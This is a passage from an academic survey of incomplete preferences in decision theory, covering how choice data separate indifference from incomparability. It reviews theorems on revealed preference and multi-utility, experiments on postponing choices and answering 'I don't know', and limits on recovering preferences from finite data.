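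Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, replace this condition with a weaker one, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. Under the new axiom, the agent must accept an option from a menu only if, for *every* option she accepts there, she has accepted the first option from at least one menu containing both. The consumer has accepted y from a menu containing z but never from one containing x, so he may reject y.

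When choices satisfy the standard axiom, every accepted option is better than every rejected one. *What kind of preference maximization does the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority characterize?* (Lombardi, 2010) describes a weaker requirement, that each rejected option is dominated by at least one accepted option. In the example, x dominates y, so z does not have to.

The new axiom still excludes strict cycles. Suppose the agent accepts only x from x and y, only y from y and z, and only z from x and z. Whatever she accepts from all three, she rejected in one of the pairs. Accepting it from all three would show that it is not worse than the other option in that pair, so she should have accepted it there too.

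It also distinguishes two rules for predicting choice that pairwise choices could not distinguish. Under the second rule, the agent adopts one of her utilities and maximises it. In the earlier example, this meant that she never chose the lottery Z from a menu that also contained b and an even chance of a or c. But she accepts Z when it is paired with either of the other two options. Those two are the only options she accepts from the menu of three, so the axiom requires her to accept Z there too. An observer who sees her reject Z from that menu can conclude that she follows the second rule, or at least that she does not follow the first.

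*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) uses Eliaz and Ok's theorem that, for a finite set of options, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some preorder generates them in this way.

### What a third option reveals

The consumer accepts both y and z when they are the only options. If he were indifferent between them, x would be better than z, because x is better than y, and he would reject z when x is available. He accepts z even then, so he cannot rank y and z. He can't be indifferent between x and z either, since z would then be better than y, and he would reject y when z is available. The observer has recovered the whole preference. In Mandler's cycle of status quo choices, the observer had to know in advance that the consumer preferred x to y, but here the choice between x and y reveals it.

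The same reasoning works for any preorder. If the agent is indifferent between two options, any third option that is better or worse than one is also better or worse, respectively, than the other. So if some third option is strictly better or strictly worse than only one of the two, the agent is not indifferent between them. If the agent also accepts both options when choosing from the pair, they are incomparable.

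Suppose neither x nor y is strictly better than the other, and both stand in the same strict relations to every other option. Then we cannot tell from choice data whether they are tied or incomparable. Any strict ranking that a tie would imply already holds, so the agent's strict preferences and the options she accepts from every menu are the same under both descriptions.

Many preferences can fit the same choices. We can sort the options into groups whose members all have the same strict relations to everything else. Within a group, any combination of ties and incomparabilities fits the data, as long as the ties are transitive. An agent who accepts everything from every menu drawn from three options has one group of three, which allows five preferences: all three options tied, one of the three possible pairs tied, or no ties at all.

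When neither of two options is strictly preferred to the other, a difference in their strict relations to other options proves that they are incomparable. When there is no such difference, Eliaz and Ok treat the options as tied by convention, and they call a preorder that follows this convention regular. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices from pairs determine exactly one regular preorder. The convention is sensible for many purposes, because the agent treats the two options as interchangeable in every observable choice. But the uniqueness comes partly from the convention, since two options with the same strict relations to everything on offer could still be incomparable.

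### An example and the small-improvement test

Suppose an agent has two utility functions, which give the options x, y and z the values (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). She cannot rank x and y, and she prefers z to both. A second agent has the single utility function (0, 0, 1), so she is indifferent between x and y and also prefers z to both. Both agents accept x and y when z is absent, and only z when it is present, so they make the same choices from every menu of these options.

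Now add an option x⁺ that is slightly better than x:

| Option | First agent, first utility | First agent, second utility | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x⁺ | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both agents accept only x⁺ when the alternative is x. When the alternative is y, the second agent again accepts only x⁺, but the first accepts both, because her second utility is still higher for y. For the first agent, x⁺ is better than x but not better than y, so x and y no longer have the same strict relations.

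Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. Ronald de Sousa gave an early version in *The Good and the True* (1974). Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took the mark of incommensurability to be that one option can be improved without becoming better than the other. Ruth Chang used the argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) to show that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par", but in the terminology used here they are incomparable, because neither is at least as good as the other.

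The test can only refute indifference. If the woman with two job offers would accept either one, and would still accept either after the first employer adds $100 a year, she was not indifferent. If the extra $100 makes her reject the second job, she may have been indifferent, or her range of indecision may have been narrower than $100. In the table, if both of the first agent's values for x were 1 higher, that agent would prefer x to y, and the two agents would again make the same choices.

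An ideal observer could still establish indifference by testing arbitrarily small improvements. Suppose every improvement of x, however small, is strictly better than y, and every improvement of y is strictly better than x. Continuity then gives x ≽ y and y ≽ x. This is Savage's bonus again, but it no longer requires complete preferences, because the record now shows when the agent would accept either option. With forced single choices, an undecided agent could switch to the improved option only because of a tie-breaking rule.

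### Vague, unknown or too small to notice

A philosopher who believes that every pair has a ranking can explain the test's results differently. John Broome has argued that apparent incomparability is often vagueness. On this view "better" has several acceptable precise meanings, and the table can represent each one with one of the first agent's utilities. On each meaning, either x is better than y or y is better than x, so it is true that the pair has a ranking. But the direction varies between meanings, so it is indeterminate which option is better.

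This account predicts the same choices as the original one if the agent strictly prefers an option only when at least one acceptable meaning counts in its favour and none counts against it, so choice data cannot distinguish the two accounts. They describe a person with these two utilities differently, but an observer who wants to recover the utilities does not need to settle which description is right.

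The choices are harder to explain by ignorance. Suppose either x or y is better for the first agent, but she doesn't know which. If she treated her two utilities as equally likely to be correct and averaged them, x and y would both be worth 0.5 and x⁺ would be worth 0.6, so she would reject y in favour of x⁺. Anyone who appeals to ignorance to explain why she accepts both y and x⁺ therefore has to assume that she does not average over her uncertainty. Her judgments then leave x and y unranked, even if one is in fact better for her, and cognitive preference consists of those judgments.

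Differences too small to notice are a more serious problem for the test. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a threshold model that goes back to R. Duncan Luce, in which an agent has a single utility function but strictly prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed amount. Let the threshold be 1, and let x, y and x⁺ have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The agent strictly prefers x⁺ to x, but is willing to choose either option when y is paired with x or with x⁺. An observer applying the test would conclude that x and y are incomparable, but the agent may just be unable to notice such small differences in utility.

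The observer can guard against this by improving each option in turn. Suppose the agent has a single utility with a threshold, and prefers x⁺ to x and y⁺ to y. The utility of x⁺ then exceeds that of x by more than the threshold. If x⁺ is not noticeably better than y, its utility exceeds that of y by at most the threshold, so x has a lower utility than y. By the same reasoning, if y⁺ is not noticeably better than x, then y has a lower utility than x. Both cannot be true, so the agent must strictly prefer x⁺ to y, y⁺ to x, or both.

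An agent with conflicting criteria can fail to have either. Lederman's consumer of apples and oranges could trade two apples for three oranges, or two oranges for three apples. A fourth piece of fruit in return would improve either trade, but if she has no rate of exchange between apples and oranges, neither improved trade is better than the original version of the other. In the table, a y⁺ worth 0.1 and 1.1 under the first agent's two utilities has the same effect.

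Lederman uses these four trades to criticise Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's axiom for lotteries. It requires that if f₁ is incomparable to g₁ and f₂ is incomparable to g₂, then mixing f₁ with f₂ and g₁ with g₂ in the same proportions produces incomparable lotteries. Each improved trade is incomparable to the original version of the other. The axiom therefore makes an even chance of the two improved trades incomparable to an even chance of the two originals, even though the first lottery only adds a piece of fruit to each outcome of the second. Anyone who accepts the pattern behind the test and thinks that better prizes make a better lottery has to reject the axiom.

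### One strict preference is enough for lotteries

With lotteries, the observer can improve an option slightly by adding a small chance of something better, so he doesn't need a new prize like x⁺. If the agent has an expected multi-utility representation and at least one strict preference, these small improvements are enough to recover all her indifferences and incomparabilities.

Let her strictly prefer some lottery r to some lottery s. Then p ≽ q exactly when, for every α strictly between 0 and 1,

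(1−α)p + αr ≻ (1−α)q + αs.

She weakly prefers p to q exactly when mixing r into p and s into q, in the same proportion, always gives a strict preference. The proof uses her set of utilities U.

1. *From weak preference to mixtures.* Suppose p ≽ q. Every utility in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q, and r at least as high as s. At least one gives r a higher value than s. The mixture with r therefore has at least as high an expected value as the mixture with s under every utility, and a higher one under at least one, so she strictly prefers it.
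2. *From mixtures to weak preference.* Suppose she strictly prefers the mixture with r for every α. Then every utility gives it at least as high an expected value as the mixture with s. As α approaches 0, the mixtures approach p and q, and the inequalities survive in the limit. Hence every utility gives p at least as high a value as q, and p ≽ q.

The right-hand side of the equivalence involves only strict preferences, and the record shows all of them. So if two agents of this kind accept the same options from every pair of lotteries, and reject an option from at least one pair, they have the same weak preference and the same cone of utilities.

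We can apply this to the two agents in the table without using x⁺. Both strictly prefer z to x, so let r be z, s be x, and α be 0.1. The observer offers a choice between two lotteries. The first gives a 90% chance of x and a 10% chance of z, and the second gives a 90% chance of y and a 10% chance of x. Under the first agent's two utilities, the first lottery is worth 1.1 and 0.2, and the second is worth 0.1 and 0.9. She accepts both, so she does not judge x at least as good as y. For the second agent, the first lottery is worth 0.1 and the second is worth 0, so she accepts only the first.

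If α is too large, an observer cannot detect the difference. The first agent is undecided between the two mixtures only when α is below one third. At 0.4, the first mixture is better under both utilities. A mixture that is strictly better at one value of α is also strictly better at every larger value, so the observer should use the smallest α he can. If she accepts both mixtures at one small α, that is enough to show that p ≽ q is false, but showing that it is true requires strict preferences at arbitrarily small values.

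The method fails if the agent has no strict preferences. Suppose she cares only about the expected number of guests at a party, but cannot say whether more guests would be better or worse. Her set of utilities is {u, −u}, where u is the number of guests. She weakly prefers one lottery to another only if both utilities rank it at least as high, which happens only when the expected numbers are equal. She is indifferent between such lotteries, and all others are incomparable. Since she never has a strict preference, she accepts either lottery in every pair, just like someone who is indifferent between all lotteries.

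If no strict preference exists, the reverse of every favourable shift of probability is also favourable, so the cone of favourable shifts is a linear space. With three prizes, this space can be the whole plane (total indifference), any line through the origin (a preference represented by the pair u and −u), or the origin alone (no two different lotteries are comparable). All of these preferences produce the same record.

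An experimenter can usually tell incomparability from indifference by adding something the agent certainly wants, such as money. If she is undecided between a small party and a large one, she will still accept either after the experimenter adds a small chance of a dollar to the small one. If she is indifferent, she will accept only the small party with the chance of a dollar. This assumes that her preferences over parties and money together satisfy the axioms, and that the added chance is too small to settle her indecision.

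### Theorems that start from strict preference

The derivation starts from a closed weak preference. Some theorems start from strict preference instead, and they give the same answer except at the boundaries of a range of indecision.

One of these is Evren's. He assumes that strict preference is nonempty, satisfies independence, and survives any sufficiently small change to either lottery. There is then a compact set of utilities such that P ≻ Q exactly when *every* utility in the set gives P a strictly higher expected value than Q. If all the utilities assign 1 to one fixed lottery and 0 to another that is strictly worse, the set is unique up to its closed convex hull. To extend the theorem to weak preference, Evren treats two lotteries as tied if they have the same strictly better lotteries and the same strictly worse ones, with at least one of each. This is Eliaz and Ok's convention with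 the last condition added. An agent with no strict preferences never meets that condition.

Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni begin with the same kind of strict preference, but assume that a best and a worst lottery exist. They define weak preference differently: p is weakly preferred to q if every lottery strictly better than p is also strictly better than q. As Evren notes, this relation has a representation like that of Dubra and colleagues. The mixing formula recovers this weak preference from strict preference. Every utility now gives r a higher value than s, so the first step of the proof still holds, and the limit in the second step again turns strict inequalities into weak ones.

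The definitions differ when the agent with utilities (1, t, 0), where t ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, compares b with a lottery that gives exactly a 20% chance of a. She strictly prefers b under Dubra and colleagues' definition. Under Galaabaatar and Karni's, she weakly but not strictly prefers b, and she does not weakly prefer the lottery. Under Evren's, she cannot rank them. She weakly prefers b according to the mixing formula, so the formula does not recover Evren's weak preference at this boundary. All three definitions agree if the chance of a is 19% or 21%.

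In *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, Karni (2011) states that the definition of weak preference he devised with Galaabaatar makes it possible to distinguish indifference from non-comparability. He limits the claim to non-trivial preorders, which again excludes the agent with no strict preferences.

Gorno (*A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, 2017) shows that under the axioms of Dubra and colleagues, one can choose a set in which every function is an Aumann utility, meaning that it gives a higher expected value to whatever the agent strictly prefers. In the three-prize example, it is enough to drop the endpoints 0.2 and 0.8 and keep every t between them. This does not contradict the earlier result that compactness, closed preferences and strict monotonicity cannot normally all hold, because the new set is not compact.

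The observer can also recover weak preference by collecting every function that respects all the strict preferences he has seen. If there is at least one strict preference, these functions respect every tie as well. When p and q are tied, the mixing formula applies in both directions, and in the limit the two lotteries must have equal expected values. Gorno's theorem guarantees that the collection contains enough functions to represent the agent's weak preference.

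If there are no strict preferences, every function passes the observer's test, because there are no strict preferences to violate. The set of all these functions makes any two different lotteries incomparable, while Eliaz and Ok's convention makes them tied. Both results fit the choices of the woman with the party guests, but neither matches her actual preference.

### Sequences of trades

In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), Mandler defines an agent as indifferent between two options when the same options are better than each and the same options are worse than each. He shows that this holds exactly when exchanging one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into one that takes the agent from a better option to a worse one. Two unranked options are incomparable if exchanging them can do this.

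To see why, take two options y and z, neither of which is strictly better than the other. Suppose some option x is better than y but not better than z. A sequence that starts with x and ends with z is harmless, but it becomes harmful if the agent then exchanges z for y. Or suppose y is better than some option w, but z is not better than w. A sequence from z to w is harmless, but it becomes harmful if the agent starts with y and exchanges it for z first. The same arguments work with y and z reversed. If y and z are better than the same options and worse than the same options, replacing one with the other at the start or end of a sequence never changes whether the sequence is harmful.

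The consumer of beer and wine is in the first situation when he swaps x for z and then z for y. An observer who sees both trades and knows that he would accept only x from x and y can infer that both trades were between incomparable options, because if he had been indifferent between the options in either trade, he would have refused the other.

Mandler's claim that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness is compatible with Eliaz and Ok's result. In a single decision, an agent may choose either of two unranked options, whether she is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. Eliaz and Ok compare her choices across several menus, which reveals differences in how the two options rank strictly against other options, the same differences that make some sequences of trades harmful.

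For the same reason, trades cannot distinguish cases that choices from menus cannot distinguish. If the only options are x, y and z from the table, both agents can swap x for y and back as often as they like without losing anything. If x⁺ is also available, the first agent can trade x⁺ for y and then y for x, which is worse than x⁺. The second agent would refuse to trade x⁺ for y. Mandler's condition therefore requires the same extra option as the small-improvement test. He also defines incompleteness in a way that draws on the philosophical theory of incommensurability.

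Under this definition, indifference is very rare once preferences can be incomplete. If an agent's exchange rate between two goods can be anything in a range, however narrow, no two different bundles have equal value at every rate, so the agent is not indifferent between any of them.

An undecided agent who understands the danger may never make a harmful sequence of trades, but this caution can also show in the agent's choices. If the consumer started with z, he might accept y in exchange. If he has just given up x to get z, he has a reason to refuse the same offer, because accepting it would leave him worse off than he was with x. Someone indifferent between y and z has no such reason to let past trades affect the decision. To use this evidence, an observer must record what the agent held earlier as well as what the agent holds now.

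## Experiments on incomplete preferences in people

The results on third options, small improvements and sequences of trades assume an observer who sees many choices without error, but an experimenter sees only a few dozen answers from people who get tired and make mistakes. Most experimenters who look for incomparability therefore add a response to the forced choice, such as postponing or answering "I don't know", and count how often people use it. To treat that response as evidence of incomparability, they have to assume that people don't use it for other reasons.

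### Paying to postpone

Danan tested his link between indecision and postponement in a 2006 experiment with Anthony Ziegelmeyer. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues describe the design in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). Subjects could commit immediately to either a risky lottery or a sum of cash, with a small amount added to the prizes, or keep both options open and choose a week later without the addition. Danan and Ziegelmeyer classified subjects as undecided if they preferred keeping both options open to each of the improved commitments. As in Danan's theory, the added money rules out indifference as the reason for postponing, but subjects may still postpone because they expect to learn something useful before they choose.

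Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments using five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could postpone by answering "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject and asked for a final choice from it, and one subject in four won the headset she chose. A winner who had postponed at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. One who had chosen and then changed her mind paid £4 or £6. After exclusions, 35% of the 154 people who were free to postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed at nearly half the menus.

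In the first experiment, subjects could try out the headsets before their final choice, so they may have paid to postpone in order to learn more. In the second, subjects still postponed even though the experimenters offered them no new information, and the rate of postponement was not significantly different. But the comparison doesn't show that information made no difference, because the experimenters also halved the price of postponing.

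Subjects may also postpone to save the effort of deciding. This is harder to rule out because the £0.50 fee applies to only one menu in 26 and one subject in four, which comes to about half a penny per postponement. The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, where there is nothing to decide and postponing only risks a fee. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who postponed at such menus, leaving 86 in that group. The second experiment had no single-item menus, so it could not detect such people.

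A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecision played a part. People who postponed scored higher on indecisiveness than those who never did. Among the people who had to choose every time, 47% of the most indecisive third made fully consistent choices, against 70% of the most decisive third.

People who could postpone were also more consistent, with 71% having no cycles in their choices, against 57% of those who had to choose. But someone who makes fewer choices has fewer opportunities to contradict herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who choose at random from the same menus and subtracting the share who were consistent by chance. The corrected figures are 61% and 57%, so most of the difference disappears.

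### Leaving the choice to chance

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) had subjects choose between a lottery with known chances and a bet with unknown chances over the same two sums of money. Subjects could also let a random device choose for them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the subjects did so more than once. Indifference is unlikely to explain this, because if the lottery's chance of paying the larger sum varies from pair to pair while the bet stays the same, someone with complete preferences who wants the larger sum is indifferent between the lottery and the bet for at most one value of that chance.

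People may just like to randomise, though. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) notes that randomising can also protect people against unknown probabilities, which would make it attractive even to someone with complete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran a further experiment that charged a small amount for using the randomising device. Of the subjects who used it more than once, half always refused to pay and about a third always paid. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the refusals fit incomplete preferences and the payments fit a taste for randomising. The refusals are only weak evidence of incompleteness, because someone with a slight taste for randomising would also refuse to pay.

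In experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, between 50% and 75% of subjects chose to randomise over a range of neighbouring questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that complete preferences that violate independence could produce the same behaviour.

### Selecting several options

Eliaz and Ok's theory requires a record of every option a person would accept. Gerasimou collected such records from 138 people, who saw 50 menus of two to four options and marked the ones they would accept. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. If the experimenter drew a menu on which a subject had marked only some options, the subject later picked one of those she had marked and kept all her cash. If she had marked every option, she received one at random.

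Marking every option is therefore risky for someone who strictly prefers one of them. An indifferent subject neither gains nor loses by it. An undecided subject who marks both options of a pair gives up the chance to think again, so she may mark only one.

Subjects marked both options on 16% of the two-option menus, and 71% of subjects marked every option on at least one menu. Gerasimou then looked for the complete preference, with ties allowed, that best fitted each person's choices. For 100 of the 138 people, he found one that fitted after setting aside at most 15 of their 50 choices. Of these 100 preferences, 83% had at least one tie.

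The method considers only complete preferences, so these ties are not evidence against incomparability. No complete preference explains which options the consumer of beer and wine accepts, so the method would count at least one of his choices as a mistake. Gerasimou's subjects were on average about 11 choices away from a perfect fit. Some of those deviations may be errors, and others may be the pattern that Eliaz and Ok use to recognise incomparability. Separating them would require fitting incomplete preferences to the same data.

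Subjects took 7.6 seconds on average when they marked both options of a pair and 5.8 seconds when they marked one. The difference might reflect hesitation, the extra click needed to mark a second option, or both, so the response times are inconclusive.

### Answering "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti let people state directly that they have no ranking, and try to give them an incentive to do so honestly. The gambles' payoffs depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One reference gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, and the other paid $14 and $2 respectively. Each of 639 online subjects compared 25 gambles with each reference gamble. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know how they ranked them.

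An experimenter who pays people for their choice from a pair has to decide what happens after "I don't know". If a coin settles it, people who like randomising will give that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti avoid this by never paying subjects directly for these answers:

1. The subject compares the gambles and gives one of the four answers each time.
2. An algorithm uses her rankings and ties to estimate what she likes, and ignores every comparison she answered with "I don't know".
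3. The algorithm uses the estimate to choose a gamble for her to play.

A subject who knows which gamble she prefers should improve the algorithm's estimate by saying so. If she doesn't know, making up a ranking could distort the estimate and get her a gamble she likes less. The assumption is that subjects understand this and answer accordingly.

Nielsen and Rigotti used two algorithms. The first fits a standard utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion, then predicts whether the subject would choose a gamble with payoffs of $14 and $2 or one with payoffs of $9 and $5. This last step assigns her a complete preference even if she cannot rank the two gambles. The second algorithm starts with a set of random gambles. Each time she ranks a gamble above the reference, the algorithm replaces a member of the set with a gamble that pays a few dollars more than the one she liked,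 whatever the outcome. She then plays either the reference gamble or a random member of the set. A subject who believed the set already contained very good gambles would have a reason to hide her preferences. People answered "I don't know" about equally often under both algorithms, so these flaws probably made little difference. The incentive was also weak, since only one subject in ten received a bonus and a single answer could hardly change the estimate.

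Thirty-nine percent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once. These subjects gave that answer in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, and it made up only about 3% of all responses. If we take the answers at face value, a large minority of subjects had incomplete preferences over these gambles but could still rank most pairs.

Several checks suggest that subjects distinguished "I don't know" from a tie. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between similar gambles and to answer "I don't know" when comparing gambles whose payoffs were far apart.

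Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether people say "I don't know" when they have good reason to. They recruited 200 more subjects and hid some of the payoffs. When one gamble paid $14 or an unknown amount x, and the other paid $14 or a different unknown amount y, 36% said they didn't know. About half did so when the payoffs were long arithmetical expressions. But when both gambles contained the same unknown x and one was clearly better, 94% ranked them. These results show that people are willing to say they don't know, but not that those who say it about simple gambles have the same kind of difficulty.

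Another check is less informative. If a subject can't rank a gamble against the reference, she should not rank the reference above a second gamble that pays more than the first in both events. About 80% or more of the relevant strict rankings were in the right direction, but the figures for ties were almost the same, because indifference has the same implication. The check also leaves out cases where "I don't know" persists after an improvement, which the small-improvement test is meant to detect.

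People don't seem to have answered "I don't know" to save effort. The answer took them 10.5 seconds on average, against 8.8 for a strict ranking, although the difference was not quite significant, and giving it didn't shorten the task. How the experimenters explained the payment may have mattered more. When they showed every subject the details of the estimation, 31% answered "I don't know" at least once, against 41% of those who could choose whether to read them. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that the details confused people or put them off. This difference was also only marginally significant, but it suggests that the 39% depends partly on the instructions.

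Subjects could have been unsure about the chance of a verb rather than the value of the money. Nearly half said they were unsure of that chance, and 43% of these answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Nielsen and Rigotti then gave the exact probability to about 300 new subjects, and 37% of them answered "I don't know" at least once. The gaps in preferences therefore seem to come mainly from tastes, so a set of utilities describes them better than a set of probabilities.

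### Reversals and cycles

The same subjects also compared all the gambles in an ordinary forced choice. In 14% of the comparisons where they had reported a strict ranking, they chose the gamble they had ranked lower. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals may reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of. If every reversal counts as incompleteness, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences.

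That figure is weak evidence of incompleteness. Each person reported about 45 strict rankings. If everyone had complete preferences but accidentally reversed 6% of those rankings, about 94% of people would show at least one reversal. Errors at that rate are plausible, because even when one gamble paid more in both events, subjects ranked it higher only 89% of the time.

The pattern of reversals is better evidence. People reversed their rankings most often in the comparisons that drew the most "I don't know" answers from others, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Purely random slips wouldn't be concentrated like this. But people may also make more mistakes on hard comparisons even when they can rank the options, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they can't separate incompleteness from random choice here.

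Forced choices also produced more cycles. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict rankings when subjects could give any of the four answers, or 3.3% if cycles involving ties are included. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the same person had called a tie or had been unable to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti say that ties and incompleteness can explain about a third of the violations. That estimate seems too high, because 22% of the consistent comparisons also involved a tied or unranked pair.

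*Ever since Ellsberg* looks for incompleteness in choices that allowed no extra response. It reanalyses an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three securities 50 times, at changing prices. Each security paid out in a different state of the world. Suppose someone buys bundle A when B costs less than her whole budget, and at other prices buys B when she could have afforded A. Indifference between A and B can't explain this if she prefers more money to less, because when she bought A she could have bought B and more of the securities. The paper treats such a reversal as a violation of completeness, and a longer cycle without one as a violation of transitivity.

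Only 20 of the 154 people had neither direct reversals nor longer cycles. The other 134 all had at least one direct reversal, and 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no direct reversal.

The choices don't fully support the labels. A person with complete preferences also produces direct reversals if she makes a mistake or her tastes change during the experiment. The violations were also small, since reducing each budget by 3.6% before checking which bundles the subject could have afforded removes them for the median subject. The longer cycles don't require intransitive judgments, because Mandler's undecided consumer has transitive judgments and still chooses in cycles.

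### Comparing one's own life with another

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their actual income, health and social relations with a life of perfect health and social relations but a lower income. The choices were hypothetical, so no payment depended on them.

Someone with €1,800 a month first considers the other life at €900. If she prefers the other life, its income drops to €450 in the next question, and if she prefers her own, it rises to €1,350. The procedure keeps halving the range for up to ten rounds, but stops as soon as she answers "Don't know". 26% of respondents gave that answer, most of them within the first four rounds.

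Burone and Decancq considered whether these people were just inattentive. They removed 136 respondents who rushed through the survey, and found that people took longer over questions they answered with "Don't know". People in poorer health gave this answer more often. For them, a life of perfect health is further from their own, which fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding about gambles that are far apart.

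The "Don't know" answers have other possible explanations. Respondents who found the questions unclear were more likely to answer "Don't know", so part of the 26% may be confusion. The answer also ended the series of questions, which gave tired respondents a reason to choose it. The procedure has no separate answer for two lives that are equally good, so a tie may also appear as "Don't know".

The survey also gives a poor measure of how wide each person's range of indecision is. If the respondent with €1,800 answers "Don't know" at €900, the procedure reports a range from €0 to €1,800. She was not asked about other amounts, such as €700 and €1,100, where she might have had a clear view.

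This matters to a planner who wants to help the worst-off. If he values each life at the bottom of its range, 65% of the people in the lowest tenth answered "Don't know". If he uses the top of the range, the figure is 20%. Burone and Decancq argue that there is no neutral way to choose among these two rules and the compromises between them.

### Why the rates differ

The experiments that report how many people used the extra response at least once give the following figures:

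| Experiment | Extra response | People | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Postpone for a small fee | 154 | 35% |
| Gerasimou | Mark every option on the menu | 138 | 71% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, simple gambles | "I don't know" | 639 | 39% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, some payoffs hidden or complicated | "I don't know" | 200 | 76% |
| Burone and Decancq | "Don't know" | 2,050 | 26% |

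The figures of 35% and 39% are not enough to conclude that a little over a third of people have incomplete preferences. The people who postponed did so at nearly half the menus, while those who answered "I don't know" to simple gambles did so in about 7% of comparisons. The share of people who use a response at least once also tends to grow with the number of questions, and these experiments asked between 10 and 50.

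Rates of indecision also depend on what happens after people say they are unsure. In experiments from the 1980s by Michèle Cohen and colleagues, the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", and about 10% of subjects showed indecision. Robin Cubitt and colleagues (2015) let people say they were unsure but still had them name the sum at which they would switch from a lottery to cash. Only that sum affected their payment, and 87% said they were unsure at least once.

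Some of the responses include ties, and Gerasimou's 71% may consist largely of them. Nielsen and Rigotti, however, give ties a separate answer, and the fee for postponing should discourage indifferent people from postponing. Women answered "don't know" more often than men in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment but less often in Burone and Decancq's survey.

Nielsen and Rigotti regard their 39% as a lower bound, because more complicated options would leave more people undecided. This holds only if everyone who answered "I don't know" to the simple gambles really had no ranking. It is just as possible that the experiment missed undecided people, since someone who settles such cases by a rule, such as taking the gamble with the higher average, may never answer "I don't know". Offering the same people the same pairs with several different responses could show whether those who pay to postpone a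 choice are also the ones who say they don't know.

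## What finite and random choice data can identify

The uniqueness theorems for sets of utilities assume that the observer knows how the agent compares every pair of options. A real record of choices covers finitely many pairs, and many preferences usually fit it. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) shows that these preferences need not become more alike as the record grows, even if the agent's preferences are complete and she never makes a mistake.

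In their example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent prefers larger numbers. The observer asks about more and more pairs but never offers 0 itself. Suppose the smallest number he has offered is 0.01. Her choices then fit a utility that equals 1 at option 0, falls to zero at option 0.005, and rises back to 1 at option 1. This utility ranks option 0 among the best, although she likes it least. Offering smaller numbers rules out this utility, but another with its low point closer to option 0 still fits. As the sample grows, the fitted preferences converge to a preference in which 0 ties with every other number.

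If the observer knew her ranking of all the other numbers, continuity would imply that she ranks 0 lowest, so the infinite record identifies her preference. But every finite part of that record is also consistent with a dip. Chambers and colleagues show more generally that, for any preference and any pairs the observer tests, some sequence of preferences fits all the agent's answers and converges to total indifference.

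### Conditions for recovering a preference

Chambers and colleagues prove that all preferences fitted to the data converge to the same one under three conditions:

- The options form a well-behaved space, such as all lotteries over a finite list of prizes.
- The tested options come arbitrarily close to every option, and the observer eventually asks about every pair of tested options.
- The observer considers only a closed class of continuous, complete and locally strict preferences.

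A preference is locally strict if, whenever x ≽ y, there are options x′ and y′ arbitrarily close to x and y such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This rules out wide bands of ties. The class is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of preferences in it. The example violates closure because each preference with a dip is locally strict but their limit is not. Assuming that the agent never strictly prefers a smaller number to a larger one would exclude the dips.

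The theorem requires only that some preference in the class fits the choices, even if they don't come from a complete preference. So it also applies to the agent who cannot rank many bundles but always chooses by the total. In that case, more data will only make the observer more confident in an exchange rate that the agent doesn't have.

A second theorem allows for mistakes. The observer draws pairs at random, and the agent picks the better option more than half the time, with an error rate that can vary from pair to pair. If the probability of drawing a tie is zero, the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest choices converges in probability to the agent's, even if the observer doesn't know the error rates.

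This estimator treats indecision as error. Take the agent with utilities (1, t, 0) for a, b and c, where t runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The observer, who assumes she has a single utility, offers her b against lotteries that give a with a random probability p and c otherwise. If she picks b 70% of the time when undecided, b is her more frequent choice at every p below 0.8, so his estimate of its value converges to 0.8. If she picks b 30% of the time when undecided, the estimate converges to 0.2, even though her judgments are the same.

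### From a preference to a utility

An observer who has found the right preference can still go wrong when representing it by a utility. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which the preference never changes. After the k-th round of questions, the observer represents it by v/k plus a constant, where v is the agent's utility and the constant keeps the overall size of the function at 1. Each function represents the preference correctly, because only the scale and the constant change. But the functions get flatter with every round, and their limit is a constant function, which represents total indifference.

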